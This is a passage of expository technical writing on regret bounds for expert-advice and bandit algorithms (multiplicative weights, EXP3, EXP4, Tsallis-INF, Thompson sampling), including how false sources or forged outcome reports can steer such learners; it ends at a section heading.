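The weighted majority algorithm applies the same idea to sources that make yes-or-no predictions. If it halves a source's weight after each mistake, the deterministic version makes at most about 2.41 times as many mistakes as the best source, plus a term that depends on the number of sources. The randomized version has a similar bound on its expected mistakes, with a multiplier of about 1.39. Reducing the weights by less after each mistake brings these multipliers close to 2 and 1.

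Suppose each mistake multiplies a source's weight by $1-\eta$, with $\eta$ at most 1/2, and the best of $n$ sources makes $m$ mistakes. The limits on the chooser's mistakes are then

$$2(1+\eta)m + \frac{2\ln n}{\eta} \quad\text{(deterministic)}, \qquad (1+\eta)m + \frac{\ln n}{\eta} \quad\text{(randomized, in expectation)}.$$

With ten sources, 1,000 mistakes by the best source and $\eta = 0.05$, the limit is 2,192 mistakes for the deterministic rule and 1,096 expected mistakes for the randomized rule. The factor of two again comes from close votes, where the total weight may fall by a fraction of only about $\eta/2$ when the deterministic rule makes a mistake. Under the randomized rule, the total weight falls by a fraction of exactly $\eta$ times the probability of a mistake.

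No deterministic rule can do better than a multiplier of 2. If one source always says yes and another always says no, an adversary can make the chooser wrong in every round, even though one of the sources is right at least half the time. The jammer could achieve a factor of ten because the transmitter had ten options instead of two.

### When the chooser can split its budget

Some choosers don't have to pick a single option. Suppose the transmitter can send a share $p_i$ of each slot's traffic over each of the ten channels $i$. It then loses a share $\sum_i p_i \ell_i$ of the traffic, which equals the expected loss $m_t$ in the proof, so the bound of 107 slots' worth of traffic holds with certainty rather than only in expectation. The bound also holds if the jammer sees the split before deciding what to block, whereas a random draw protects the transmitter only while the draw stays secret.

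Investors can do the same by dividing their money among several analysts' recommendations. This works only when the loss from each option is proportional to its share. A hospital, for example, can't put 30% of its patient records on each of three systems and expect 30% of the benefit from each.

### Probability matching as the exact optimum

The multiplicative weights bound is nearly the best possible when there are many options and many rounds. With only a few options, other rules do better. Gravin, Peres and Sivan's *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* gives the exact optimal algorithm for two and three options under full feedback, which is a form of probability matching.

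Thomas Cover identified the worst-case adversary for two experts in 1965. This adversary tosses a fair coin each round to decide which expert gains 1 and which gains 0. The chooser's expected gain is therefore 1/2 per round whatever it does. After 10,000 rounds, the experts' totals differ by about 80 on average, so the better expert finishes about 40 ahead of the chooser on average. Every rule therefore has a worst-case regret of at least about 40, or about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$ over $T$ rounds.

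No adversary can make the optimal rule do worse than this. The rule follows each expert with the probability that the expert would finish ahead if coin tosses decided the remaining rounds. For comparison, the bound for multiplicative weights with two options is about 59.

A running forecast of the winner's final total, assuming coin tosses from now on, shows why this works. When the adversary gives an expert a point, the forecast rises by roughly that expert's chance of finishing ahead. The chooser was following that expert with the same probability, so its expected gain is about the same as the rise in the forecast. The adversary therefore can't increase the chooser's regret by departing from the coin tosses.

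The rule has a simple formula when the game may end after any round with a small probability $\delta$. The chooser follows an expert who is $d$ points behind with a probability of approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{2\delta}\right)^d.$$

If the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average, the chooser follows the trailing expert 25% of the time when the gap is 50 points and 3% when it is 200.

With three experts, the worst-case adversary tosses a coin and gives a point either to the leader alone or to each of the other two. Gravin and colleagues prove that matching against this adversary is also exactly optimal when the game can end after any round.

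This is a strong result in favour of probability matching, but it depends on where the probabilities come from. The chooser calculates them as if coin tosses will set the gains. Although it doesn't believe this, it makes the assumption because doing so gives the best protection in the worst case. The result doesn't apply to a chooser that matches probabilities based on its actual beliefs, which may be wrong in ways that an adversary can exploit.

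It may also be hard to extend to more experts. Gravin and colleagues conjectured that a "comb" adversary is close to the worst case for any number of experts. This adversary ranks the experts by their totals, then tosses a coin to decide whether the odd or even ranks gain a point. Calculations in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (2019) give strong evidence that the conjecture is false for five experts and a fixed number of rounds.

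### EXP3: learning from the chosen option only

The transmitter may be unable to check the channels it didn't use. It then learns only whether its own message got through, which is called bandit feedback. If it added up the losses it saw on each channel, the channels it used most would have the largest totals, even if they were the best channels.

EXP3 corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of having observed it. The estimated loss of option $i$ is

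$$\hat\ell_i = \begin{cases} \ell_i / p_i & \text{if the chooser picked option } i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The chooser picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the average value of the estimate is

$$p_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{p_i} + (1 - p_i)\cdot 0 = \ell_i.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased. For example, if the transmitter uses a blocked channel with probability 0.1, the estimate is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 1. EXP3 runs multiplicative weights on these estimates instead of the true losses.

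The price of partial feedback is that the estimates can be much larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. The proof instead uses the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$, which leaves a term that depends on the squared estimates. Averaged over the draw, that term is

$$\sum_i p_i \cdot p_i \left(\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)^2 = \sum_i \ell_i^2 \le K.$$

The cost per round is therefore at most $\eta K/2$, where full feedback had $\eta/8$, and the expected regret is at most

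$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}.$$

The best learning rate is $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, which gives the bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. For ten channels and 10,000 slots, the bound is about 679, compared with 107 under full feedback. If the jammer blocks the best channel 200 times, the transmitter's expected loss is at most 879 messages instead of 307.

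Much of this increase is unavoidable. In 10,000 slots, the transmitter must use at least one channel no more than 1,000 times. That is too few to reliably distinguish a 50% failure rate from a 47% one, a difference that amounts to about 300 messages over all 10,000 slots. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this reasoning to prove that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. This lower bound is only about 16 here, but worst-case regret must still grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$.

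The bound of 679 also applies to average regret, and EXP3's results can vary a lot because one observation of a rarely used option greatly changes that option's estimate. The variant EXP3.P keeps every option's probability above a minimum and slightly inflates the estimated gains. In this example, its regret is at most about 3,750 with 95% probability.

As in Newcomb's problem, low regret can be misleading when the payoffs depend on the chooser's behaviour. If the jammer blocks whichever channel the transmitter used most in the past hour, a little-used channel will rarely be blocked, but it would have been blocked much more often if the transmitter had always used it.

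### EXP4: learning which advisers to follow

Often the chooser has many advisers who recommend options, and wants to do nearly as well as the best adviser. EXP4 keeps weights on the advisers instead of the options.

1. Each adviser $j$ states a probability $\xi_j(i)$ for choosing each option $i$. An adviser who is sure gives one option a probability of 1.
2. The chooser averages these probabilities, giving adviser $j$ a share $q_j$ in proportion to its weight, and draws an option from the result.
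3. It estimates each option's loss $\hat\ell_i$ as EXP3 does.
4. It estimates adviser $j$'s loss as $\sum_i \xi_j(i)\,\hat\ell_i$ and multiplies that adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta}$ raised to the power of this estimate.

With $N$ advisers, the expected regret against the best adviser is at most

$$\sqrt{2KT\ln N}.$$

With 1,000 advisers, ten options and 10,000 rounds, EXP4's regret bound is about 1,175. If the chooser treated each adviser as an option and ran EXP3 on them, the bound would be about 11,750, which is useless because regret can't exceed 10,000. EXP4 does better because each outcome provides information about every adviser who recommended the chosen option.

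McMahan and Streeter point out in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the advantage disappears when the options outnumber the advisers. With two advisers and 1,000 options, the regret bound is about 3,700 for EXP4 and about 170 for EXP3 run on the two advisers. Beygelzimer, Langford, Li and colleagues (2010) give a version of EXP4, called EXP4.P, whose regret bound holds with high probability instead of on average. For a fixed probability, the bound is still of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$.

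The logarithm matters when sources are untrustworthy because it limits how much fake advisers can raise the bound. In the quantilizer example, a liar made the top-three rule worthless by registering ten more sources under false names. Here, if a hostile party adds 999,000 fake advisers to the original 1,000, the bound for EXP4 rises only from 1,175 to about 1,660. The fakes start with almost all the weight, but they lose it if their advice is bad.

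Like other regret guarantees, this one helps only if at least one adviser is good and no single bad choice could be disastrous. The outcomes must also be genuine, since anyone who can falsify them can shift the weights.

### What caution costs when payoffs are stable

A rule built for the worst case may learn more slowly than necessary when nobody is manipulating the payoffs. Suppose one of the ten channels is always open and the other nine are always blocked. A transmitter that follows the leader and breaks ties at random loses 0.9 messages on average, all in the first slot. Multiplicative weights with the learning rate of 0.043 loses about 54, because it takes about that many slots to shift most of the weight to the open channel.

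Nearly all of this loss comes from using the same learning rate in every round. Mourtada and Gaïffas studied a version that starts with a high rate and lowers it, using $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$ in round $t$. In the same example it loses about 1.8 messages. Its worst-case bound is $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or 152 instead of 107, but it can be run without knowing the number of rounds in advance.

They also prove a limit for random losses whose distribution stays the same. If the best of at least three options is better than every other by an average of at least $\Delta$ per round, the expected regret against it never exceeds

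$$\frac{4\ln K + 25}{\Delta},$$

however many rounds there are. For ten options and $\Delta = 0.1$ this is about 342, which improves on the worst-case bound after about 51,000 rounds. With a fixed rate tuned to the number of rounds, the regret can keep growing in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ even in the example with one open channel.

In a simulation with ten options that lost between 30% and 50% of the time, the version with a falling rate did almost as well as following the leader. Under full feedback, a chooser can therefore protect itself against an adversary and still do only slightly worse when there isn't one.

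Bandit feedback makes this harder, because the chooser must keep trying options that look worse. Rules built for stable payoffs do this sparingly. UCB1, one of the best known, adds a bonus to the average payoff of options with few trials, then picks the option with the highest total. Its regret grows with $\ln T$, while the bound for EXP3 grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\ln T$ by 1.5 and $\sqrt{T}$ by 10.

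But UCB1 has no protection if the payoffs change. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, tested it on losses that alternated between good and bad periods, with the best option's average loss always lower than the others' by a fixed gap $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the best option would have an average loss of 0 in good periods and 0.9 in bad ones, and every other option would have 0.1 and 1. UCB1's regret still grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, as did that of Thompson sampling in its standard form for stable payoffs.

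A likely reason is that these rules compare averages from different times. If the chooser picks the best option often during a bad period, that option's average loss rises, while an inferior option keeps the good average from its earlier trials. EXP3 was almost unaffected because its estimates correct for how often the chooser tries each option.

### Rules that do well in both settings

The chooser often doesn't know whether it faces an adversary. It can assume that payoffs are stable, keep testing that assumption, and switch permanently to a defensive rule if the test fails. Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins proposed an algorithm that does this in 2012. Its guarantees were within logarithmic factors of the best possible for both stable and adversarial payoffs.

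Zimmert and Seldin found a simpler rule, *Tsallis-INF*, that needs no test or switch. It uses the same loss estimates as EXP3 but a different formula for the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L_i - x)^2}.$$

Here $\hat L_i$ is option $i$'s total estimated loss so far, and $\eta_t = 2/\sqrt{t}$. The chooser sets $x$ below every $\hat L_i$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Under stable payoffs, an option that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ per round falls behind by about $\Delta t$ after $t$ rounds. The formula gives it a probability of roughly $1/(\Delta^2 t)$, which is 1% for $\Delta = 0.1$ and $t = 10{,}000$. Each try loses $\Delta$ on average, so the total loss from trying this option over $T$ rounds is about $(\ln T)/\Delta$. This is roughly the fewest tries that keep the risk of misidentifying the best option acceptably low, so trying it much more often would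 waste rounds.

Against an adversary, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT} + 1$. This bound grows at the best possible rate, without EXP3's extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, but for ten channels and 10,000 slots it is about 1,266, compared with 679 for EXP3 and 960 for a version of EXP3 that isn't given the number of rounds in advance. Tsallis-INF has a lower worst-case bound than that version only when there are at least 55 options. With fewer options, its advantage comes when the payoffs are stable.

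In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with stable payoffs, which ran for up to 10 million rounds, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by a version of Tsallis-INF with less variable loss estimates. EXP3 did about as well as UCB1 despite its weaker guarantee. When the payoffs alternated between good and bad periods, Tsallis-INF did much better than all the other rules.

Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...*, modifies Tsallis-INF so that its worst-case regret grows with $\sqrt{KL^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from a smaller term proportional to $K$. If the best channel is blocked in 200 of 10,000 slots, $\sqrt{KL^*}$ is about 45 and $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 316, though the bound also includes a constant factor that Zhang doesn't specify. The rule sets its learning rate from the losses so far, so the chooser doesn't need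 to know $L^*$ in advance. It also keeps the logarithmic regret when payoffs are stable and one option is uniquely best.

Similar guarantees are possible when the chooser never sees a numerical payoff. A search engine, for example, may learn only which of several results a user preferred. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) describes a method that fills all the places with copies of just two options, so that each outcome is a comparison between them. The regret grows with $\sqrt{KT}$ against an adversary and with $\ln T$ under stable preferences. This requires one option that, in every round, is at least as likely as not to beat each of the others.

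The guarantees for Tsallis-INF concern average regret. Zimmert and Seldin cite an earlier proof that no rule can have both the best possible average regret under stable payoffs and the best possible high-probability bound against an adversary.

Another limit applies to a chooser who tests the options for a while and then commits to one, as a hospital might do by piloting three records systems before buying. The goal is then to minimize the chance of picking the wrong option at the end, and losses during the test don't count. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2018) shows that no rule can achieve the lowest possible error rates both when payoffs are stable and when an adversary sets them. If payoffs are stable, the chooser should quickly drop the options that look bad and concentrate on the rest. But an adversary could make the best option look bad early on, so a chooser who wants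 protection against this has to keep testing all of them.

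## Thompson sampling and the limit it puts on any one hypothesis

Multiplicative weights and EXP3 start by treating every option alike. A chooser that already has beliefs, such as a hospital that suspects one of its scorers, can use Thompson sampling to act on them. In each round it draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, takes the option that is best under that hypothesis, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule once it sees the outcome.

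To see why this is probability matching, let $P(h)$ be the current probability of hypothesis $h$, and let $m(h)$ be the option that is best if $h$ is true. The chooser takes option $i$ exactly when it draws a hypothesis with $m(h) = i$, so

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \sum_{h:\, m(h) = i} P(h) = P(i \text{ is best}).$$

Suppose a news site is testing two headlines, A and B, and at first considers every click rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After a headline has had $s$ clicks and $f$ visits without a click, the site's belief about its click rate is the distribution beta($s+1$, $f+1$), which has mean $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. The table covers the test until the third visitor arrives.

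| Visitor | Belief about A | Belief about B | Chance of showing A | Rates drawn for A and B | Shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beta(1, 1) | beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 0.62, 0.35 | A | no click |
| 2 | beta(1, 2) | beta(1, 1) | 1/3 | 0.20, 0.71 | B | click |
| 3 | beta(1, 2) | beta(2, 1) | 1/6 | | | |

A greedy site would show B to the third visitor and keep showing it while B's estimated rate stayed above A's 1/3. If the true rates are 80% for A and 60% for B, there is about a 90% chance that the greedy site never goes back to A. Russo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the greedy rule also sometimes settled permanently on an inferior option.

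The site draws a plausible click *rate* for each headline. If it drew a plausible *outcome* instead, click or no click, it would keep randomizing even after it knew the rates. With the two buttons that give a reward 70% and 30% of the time, someone who simulated one press of each, picked the winner and tossed a coin for ties would choose the worse button 30% of the time forever. Psychologists study this wasteful behavior under the name "matching".

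### What the rule guarantees when the beliefs are right

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy prove a bound on the rule's average regret in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. Let $q_i$ be the initial probability that option $i$ is best. The entropy $H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ measures the chooser's uncertainty about which option that is. It is 0 if the chooser is sure and $\ln K$ if all $K$ options are equally likely. Over $T$ rounds,

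$$E[\text{regret}] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K H T}{2}}.$$

The proof compares what the chooser loses with what it learns.

1. Let $r_t$ be the expected regret in round $t$, and $I_t$ the amount by which the chooser expects that round to reduce the entropy. Russo and Van Roy show that $r_t^2 \le (K/2)\, I_t$, so the rule expects to lose a lot only when it also expects to learn a lot.
2. The expected reductions can't add up to more than $H$, the uncertainty at the start.
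3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, total regret is at most $\sqrt{T \sum_t r_t^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt{T \cdot (K/2) \cdot H}$.

For ten channels and 10,000 slots, the bound is about 339 if the transmitter starts by giving each channel an equal probability of being best, and about 165 if it gives one channel 90% and divides the other 10% evenly. EXP3's bound was 679, but it holds for every sequence of losses, while this one limits only the average regret across possible situations, weighted by the probabilities the transmitter assigns them. If it assigns the true situation a probability of 10%, regret in that situation can be up to ten times the bound, or about 3,390 messages. At 1%, the limit is 33,900, which is more messages than the transmitter sends.

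Russo and Van Roy also assume that payoffs vary by at most 1 and that the rounds are independent once the true situation is fixed. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) points out that the argument doesn't need this independence. The transmitter's beliefs can therefore cover a jammer's whole plan, even if its blocks in different rounds depend on one another. But the bound requires the transmitter's probabilities for those plans to be right, and a jammer who knows those probabilities can pick a plan that the transmitter considers very unlikely.

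A newer result counts mistakes, meaning rounds in which the chooser doesn't take the best option. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, prove that the rule makes at most twice as many on average as any other method, which confirms a conjecture from 2014. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof. The case of a single round is easy to check. If the likeliest option has probability $q$ of being best, the greedy rule errs with probability $1-q$, and Thompson sampling with probability

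$$1 - \sum_i q_i^2 \;\le\; 1 - q^2 = (1-q)(1+q) \;\le\; 2(1-q).$$

A hospital that is 70% sure of plan B errs 30% of the time if it is greedy and 42% of the time if it matches its choice probabilities to its beliefs. The full theorem covers any number of rounds, but it assumes that the initial beliefs are correct and that trying one option reveals nothing about the others. The second assumption often fails with untrusted sources. If the same consultant scored all three plans, discovering that he lied about plan C should change the hospital's opinion of plan B.

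### How the rule balances trying and earning

Thompson didn't derive his rule from a goal. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, found one that it optimizes in each round. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the unknown values of two options, $x$ the chooser's expected payoff in the next round, and $M$ the expected value of the larger of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The rule's probabilities are the ones that minimize

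$$(M - x)^2 + c\,x, \qquad c = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1 - \theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\big).$$

The squared term is the expected regret squared, and minimizing it alone would give the greedy rule. The other term penalizes a high payoff, which encourages the chooser to try the option that currently looks worse, since that is the only way to lower $x$. The penalty $c$ grows with the chooser's uncertainty about which option is better, and is zero when the chooser is certain.

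For example, suppose option 2 is worth 0.5 for certain, while option 1 is worth 0.8 with probability 0.3 and 0.3 otherwise. Then $M$ is 0.59, $c$ is 0.21, and the sum is smallest at $x = 0.485$. The greedy rule takes option 2 and gets 0.5. To get 0.485 on average, the chooser must take option 1 with probability 0.3, which is also the probability that option 1 is better.

Qu and colleagues prove that if the penalty is multiplied by any number other than 1, under some beliefs the rule commits to one option while the other might still be better. But Thompson sampling isn't the best rule of this form. They compared it with the rule that minimizes the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the chooser has a normally distributed belief about the other's value. The better rule always tries the uncertain option unless its mean is more than 0.276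 standard deviations below 0. At that threshold, Thompson sampling tries it only 39% of the time. In a simulation with two success-or-failure options, the better rule had over 30% less regret after 20 rounds.

### Three ways to use the same beliefs

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant compares Thompson sampling with two deterministic rules. One maximizes expected reward in the next round, and the other, which he calls plurality, takes the option most likely to be best. These two rules can choose very different options when a source promises an extravagant reward.

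Suppose a chooser thinks that exactly one of three sources is right. The table gives each option's payoff according to each source.

| Source | Chance it is right | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected payoff | | 7.17 | 5.52 | 10,000 |

Maximizing expected reward gives option C every time, plurality gives A every time, and Thompson sampling gives A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%.

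The maximizer always chooses Source 3's option, even though it is 99% sure that Source 3 is wrong. Source 3 promised a million, but anything above 717 would have been enough. Under Thompson sampling, Source 3 gets 1% of the choices whether it promises 11 or a billion. This limit depends on the chooser's beliefs, so a source can raise its share only by becoming more believable or by falsifying the results the chooser learns from.

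If the 1% is accurate, the cap gives up most of the available payoff, because option C is worth 10,000 on average and Thompson sampling earns only about 106. A maximizer can also protect itself by believing large promises less. If it gives a promise of size $V$ a probability of at most $5/V$, no promise can add more than 5 to an option's expected payoff, and C never overtakes A. This works only if the probability keeps falling as fast as the promises grow. A maximizer that leaves a fixed 1% chance that any promise is true can again be captured by a large enough promise.

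Plurality also ignores the size of a promise, but it always picks the option with the most belief behind it. If sources 1 and 2 had chances of 50% and 49%, it would always follow source 1, and a small shift in belief could make it always follow source 2.

Garrabrant derives the difference between plurality and Thompson sampling from two kinds of average. Let $m(h)$ be the favourite option of hypothesis $h$, $p_i$ the chance of taking option $i$, and $q_i$ the total probability of the hypotheses whose favourite is $i$. The favourite of $h$ is then taken with probability $p_{m(h)}$. The ordinary average of these chances, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses, is $\sum_i q_i p_i$. Plurality maximizes this average by always taking the option with the highest $q_i$.

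The weighted *geometric* mean multiplies the chances together instead, raising each to the power of its weight:

$$\prod_h p_{m(h)}^{P(h)} = \prod_i p_i^{q_i}.$$

To maximize it, we can maximize its logarithm, $\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. Because $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$,

$$\sum_i q_i \ln p_i - \sum_i q_i \ln q_i = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) \le 0,$$

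and the two sides are equal only when $p_i = q_i$ for every option. So the geometric mean is largest under probability matching. In the example it is about 0.49 for matching, 0.33 for a uniform pick and 0 for always taking A, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Garrabrant sees this as a kind of fairness among hypotheses, since none can be shut out to benefit the rest. Fairness describes what the rule does, but a chooser who cares only about its payoff has no obvious reason to want fairness among its own guesses. The better reason to give every hypothesis a turn is that the chooser may learn something.

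### The warning that nobody tests

A frightening warning can control a maximizer as easily as a large promise. Suppose a walker can take a road worth 8 or a forest path worth 10. A stranger says there are wolves in the forest, which would make the path worth −100, and the walker thinks there is a 2% chance this is true. The path's expected value is $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 100 = 7.8$, so a walker who maximizes each day's expected value takes the road. The road is worth 8 whether or not there are wolves, so the walker learns nothing about them and takes it again the next day. If the stranger lied, the walker loses 2 points a day forever. A supplier could use the same trick to keep a customer away from a competitor.

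Under Thompson sampling, the walker has a 98% chance of taking the path on the first day and learning its actual value. More generally, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1 as long as the true hypothesis starts with nonzero probability and the best action is better by a clear margin. While a wrong hypothesis continues to influence the choice, the chooser keeps testing its predictions.

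The maximizer errs by looking only one day ahead. Over two days, trying the path and returning to the road if there are wolves earns an average of 17.76 points, compared with 16 for the road. But if the stranger responds by raising the threatened loss from 100 points to 10,000, trying the path is worthwhile only for someone who expects to make the trip at least 103 times.

Adding a little random exploration to a greedy rule doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose the stranger says that the wolves come only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A walker who tests the path with probability $1/t$ on day $t$ has a 29% chance of never testing it on those days. Thompson sampling does better because its choices vary only when the best action differs between hypotheses. On an ordinary day the path is best under every hypothesis, so the walker takes it. On a supposed wolf day the walker still takes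 it with 98% probability until the question is settled.

### Where matching goes wrong

Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit combination lock. Each round, the chooser can either guess the combination, for a reward of 10 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, or pass, for a reward of 9. If each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, the best action under each hypothesis is to guess its combination, so Thompson sampling never passes. Its first guess earns 1.000009 on average, while passing would earn 9 for certain.

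If the combination stays the same, the chooser will eventually find it, after about 500,000 wrong guesses that each score 8 points less than passing. It then gains 1 point a round over passing, so it breaks even after about 4.5 million rounds in total. Russo and Van Roy's bound allows for this, because with a million options it exceeds the greatest possible loss until about round 6.9 million. Sellke and Valiant's mistake count would be no help even if their theorem applied, because a pass that scores 9 and a guess that scores 1 each count as one mistake.

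*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) changes the target from the best action to one that is good enough. In each round, the chooser draws a hypothesis and takes the first action on its list whose payoff under that hypothesis meets a set threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 options with fixed payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary Thompson sampling will try a new option in almost every early round, because something better than the best so far almost certainly remains. Finding an option with a payoff of at least 0.95 takes only about 20 tries on average. In the lock example, a chooser with a threshold of 9 always passes if passing comes first on its list, but again guesses every time if passing comes last.

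Another fix is to treat the combination as random within a single hypothesis, "the lock has some unknown combination". Thompson sampling then passes, because passing is the best action under that hypothesis. The chooser has the same beliefs in both versions, yet it earns 9 in one and about 1 in the other. Plurality has the same defect, but the grouping makes no difference to a maximizer.

A liar can exploit Thompson sampling by persuading the chooser to split a hypothesis in two. Suppose the chooser gives a probability of 40% to the hypothesis that a certain source is "sometimes right", under which the source's option pays 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. That averages 3, so if another option pays 5, the source's option is never the favourite and gets no share of the choices. If the chooser instead considers two hypotheses, "right this time" at 12% and "wrong this time" at 28%,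 the total is still 40%, but the source's option now gets 12% of the choices. A liar can also use false names if the chooser trusts every name equally. By adding ten, a liar who was one of ten sources raises its share from 10% to 55%.

The cap also limits only how often a hypothesis determines the action, not how much damage the action can do. If the chooser is 99% sure that an action would be catastrophic and 1% sure that it is the best one available, Thompson sampling takes it 1% of the time, even if the benefit would be tiny. Over 100 rounds, the chance of taking it at least once is 63%. Learning from a mistake doesn't help if there are no choices left to make after it. A maximizer would refuse unless the possible benefit were at least 99 times as large as the harm. The chooser could forbid any action that would be catastrophic under a reasonably likely hypothesis, but then the stranger's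 story about wolves would work again.

### When an adversary sets the payoffs

Standard Thompson sampling assumes that each option has a fixed success rate, so it did badly in Zimmert and Seldin's test with alternating good and bad periods. Each period was 1.6 times as long as the one before, so changes never became rare compared with the amount of data the rule had.

Thompson sampling can do much better under full feedback. In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (2019), the chooser predicts a sequence of bits one at a time, acting as if they came from a coin with a fixed unknown bias. Whatever sequence an adversary chooses, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{q(1-q)T}$, where $q$ sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. On some sequences, regret is at most 1. Each bit reveals how both predictions would have done, so an option's record stays current even when the chooser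 stops picking it.

In *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, Terenin and Negrea (2025) instead give the chooser beliefs about the adversary's future moves. The chooser does not try to infer fixed success rates from the past. In each round it does the following.

1. Add up what each option has actually paid so far.
2. Draw one imaginary future from the beliefs, with a payoff for every option in every remaining round.
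3. Take the option with the highest combined total.

This extends Gravin and colleagues' optimal rule for two and three experts, in which coin tosses decide the imaginary future. Terenin and Negrea instead use independent normal draws, which are easier to analyse with many options. The chooser gives a lead more weight when fewer rounds remain, because the adversary has less time to reverse it. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the draws have a variance of 1/2, and option A is 10 points ahead of option B. The chooser takes B with probability 42% if 2,500 rounds remain, 16% if 100 remain and 2% if 25 remain.

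Their proof splits regret into two parts. One is the regret that the chooser would expect if its imaginary adversary were real. The other is the excess that the real adversary can add by behaving differently. With $N$ options, the total is at most

$$2\sqrt{T \ln N}.$$

Terenin and Negrea state this for payoffs between −1 and 1, but their proof gives it only for a range half as wide, such as 0 to 1. For ten channels and 10,000 slots, the bound is about 303, compared with 107 for multiplicative weights. The method's advantage is that it still works with infinitely many options, such as every price between 0 and 1, as long as nearby prices earn similar amounts. The regret then grows with $\sqrt{T \ln(1+\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ limits how steeply the payoff can change with the price.

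Under bandit feedback, the chooser can't total each option's payoffs, because it sees only the payoffs of the options it took. In *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, Xu and Zeevi (2023) have the chooser construct new beliefs each round by solving an optimization problem designed to keep regret low, and then act on those beliefs by Bayesian reasoning. The method needs no initial beliefs and covers adversarial payoffs. In their experiments, it also did well when payoffs were stable and when the payoff distribution changed over time.

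In both methods, the probabilities no longer represent the chooser's beliefs, so the cap on distrusted sources disappears. With Terenin and Negrea's normal draws, each of ten options starts with a 10% chance of being chosen, including one that the chooser thinks is only 1% likely to be the best.

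## When the reported outcomes are false

Multiplicative weights, EXP3 and Thompson sampling all learn from how past choices turned out, so someone who can falsify the reported outcomes can steer their later choices without changing what any option is really worth.

### Why a regret guarantee doesn't help

Suppose the transmitter runs EXP3 on its ten channels for 10,000 slots. Nine channels always work, while channel 1 loses half its messages at random. A spy can listen to channel 1 and wants the transmitter to use it. She can't block messages, but she can forge the receipts that tell the transmitter whether a message arrived. She makes every message on the nine good channels look lost and doesn't change the receipts for channel 1.

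1. EXP3's regret bound of 679 holds for every sequence of losses, including the forged one.
2. On the forged record, using any other channel instead of channel 1 costs 0.5 messages on average.
3. The transmitter therefore uses the other channels at most 679/0.5, or 1,358, times on average.
4. It uses channel 1 at least 8,642 times on average and loses about 4,321 messages or more. Any other channel would have lost none.

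The bound still holds, but it compares the transmitter with the best channel according to the record, and the spy decided which channel that was. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) bases its analysis on this point. A chooser who sees only the payoffs of the options it takes can't tell an altered record from one in which the payoffs are real, so every guarantee applies to the altered payoffs.

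The spy also needs few forgeries. She acts only when the transmitter uses a good channel, which happens at most 1,358 times on average. A better learning rule, one with lower regret, would abandon the good channels sooner, so she would need even fewer. She would need many more under full feedback, where the transmitter sees the results for all ten channels, because she would have to falsify the results for all nine good ones in more than half of the slots.

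A regret guarantee also may not stop someone from promoting a worse option if choosing it adds little to the chooser's loss. In an example from Ma and Zhou, one option loses 0.999 per round and the other loses 1, over a million rounds. A chooser who always takes the worse option has a regret of 1,000, which is within EXP3's bound of about 1,665 for two options. If the options are products, the seller of the better one makes no sales.

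### How little alteration it takes

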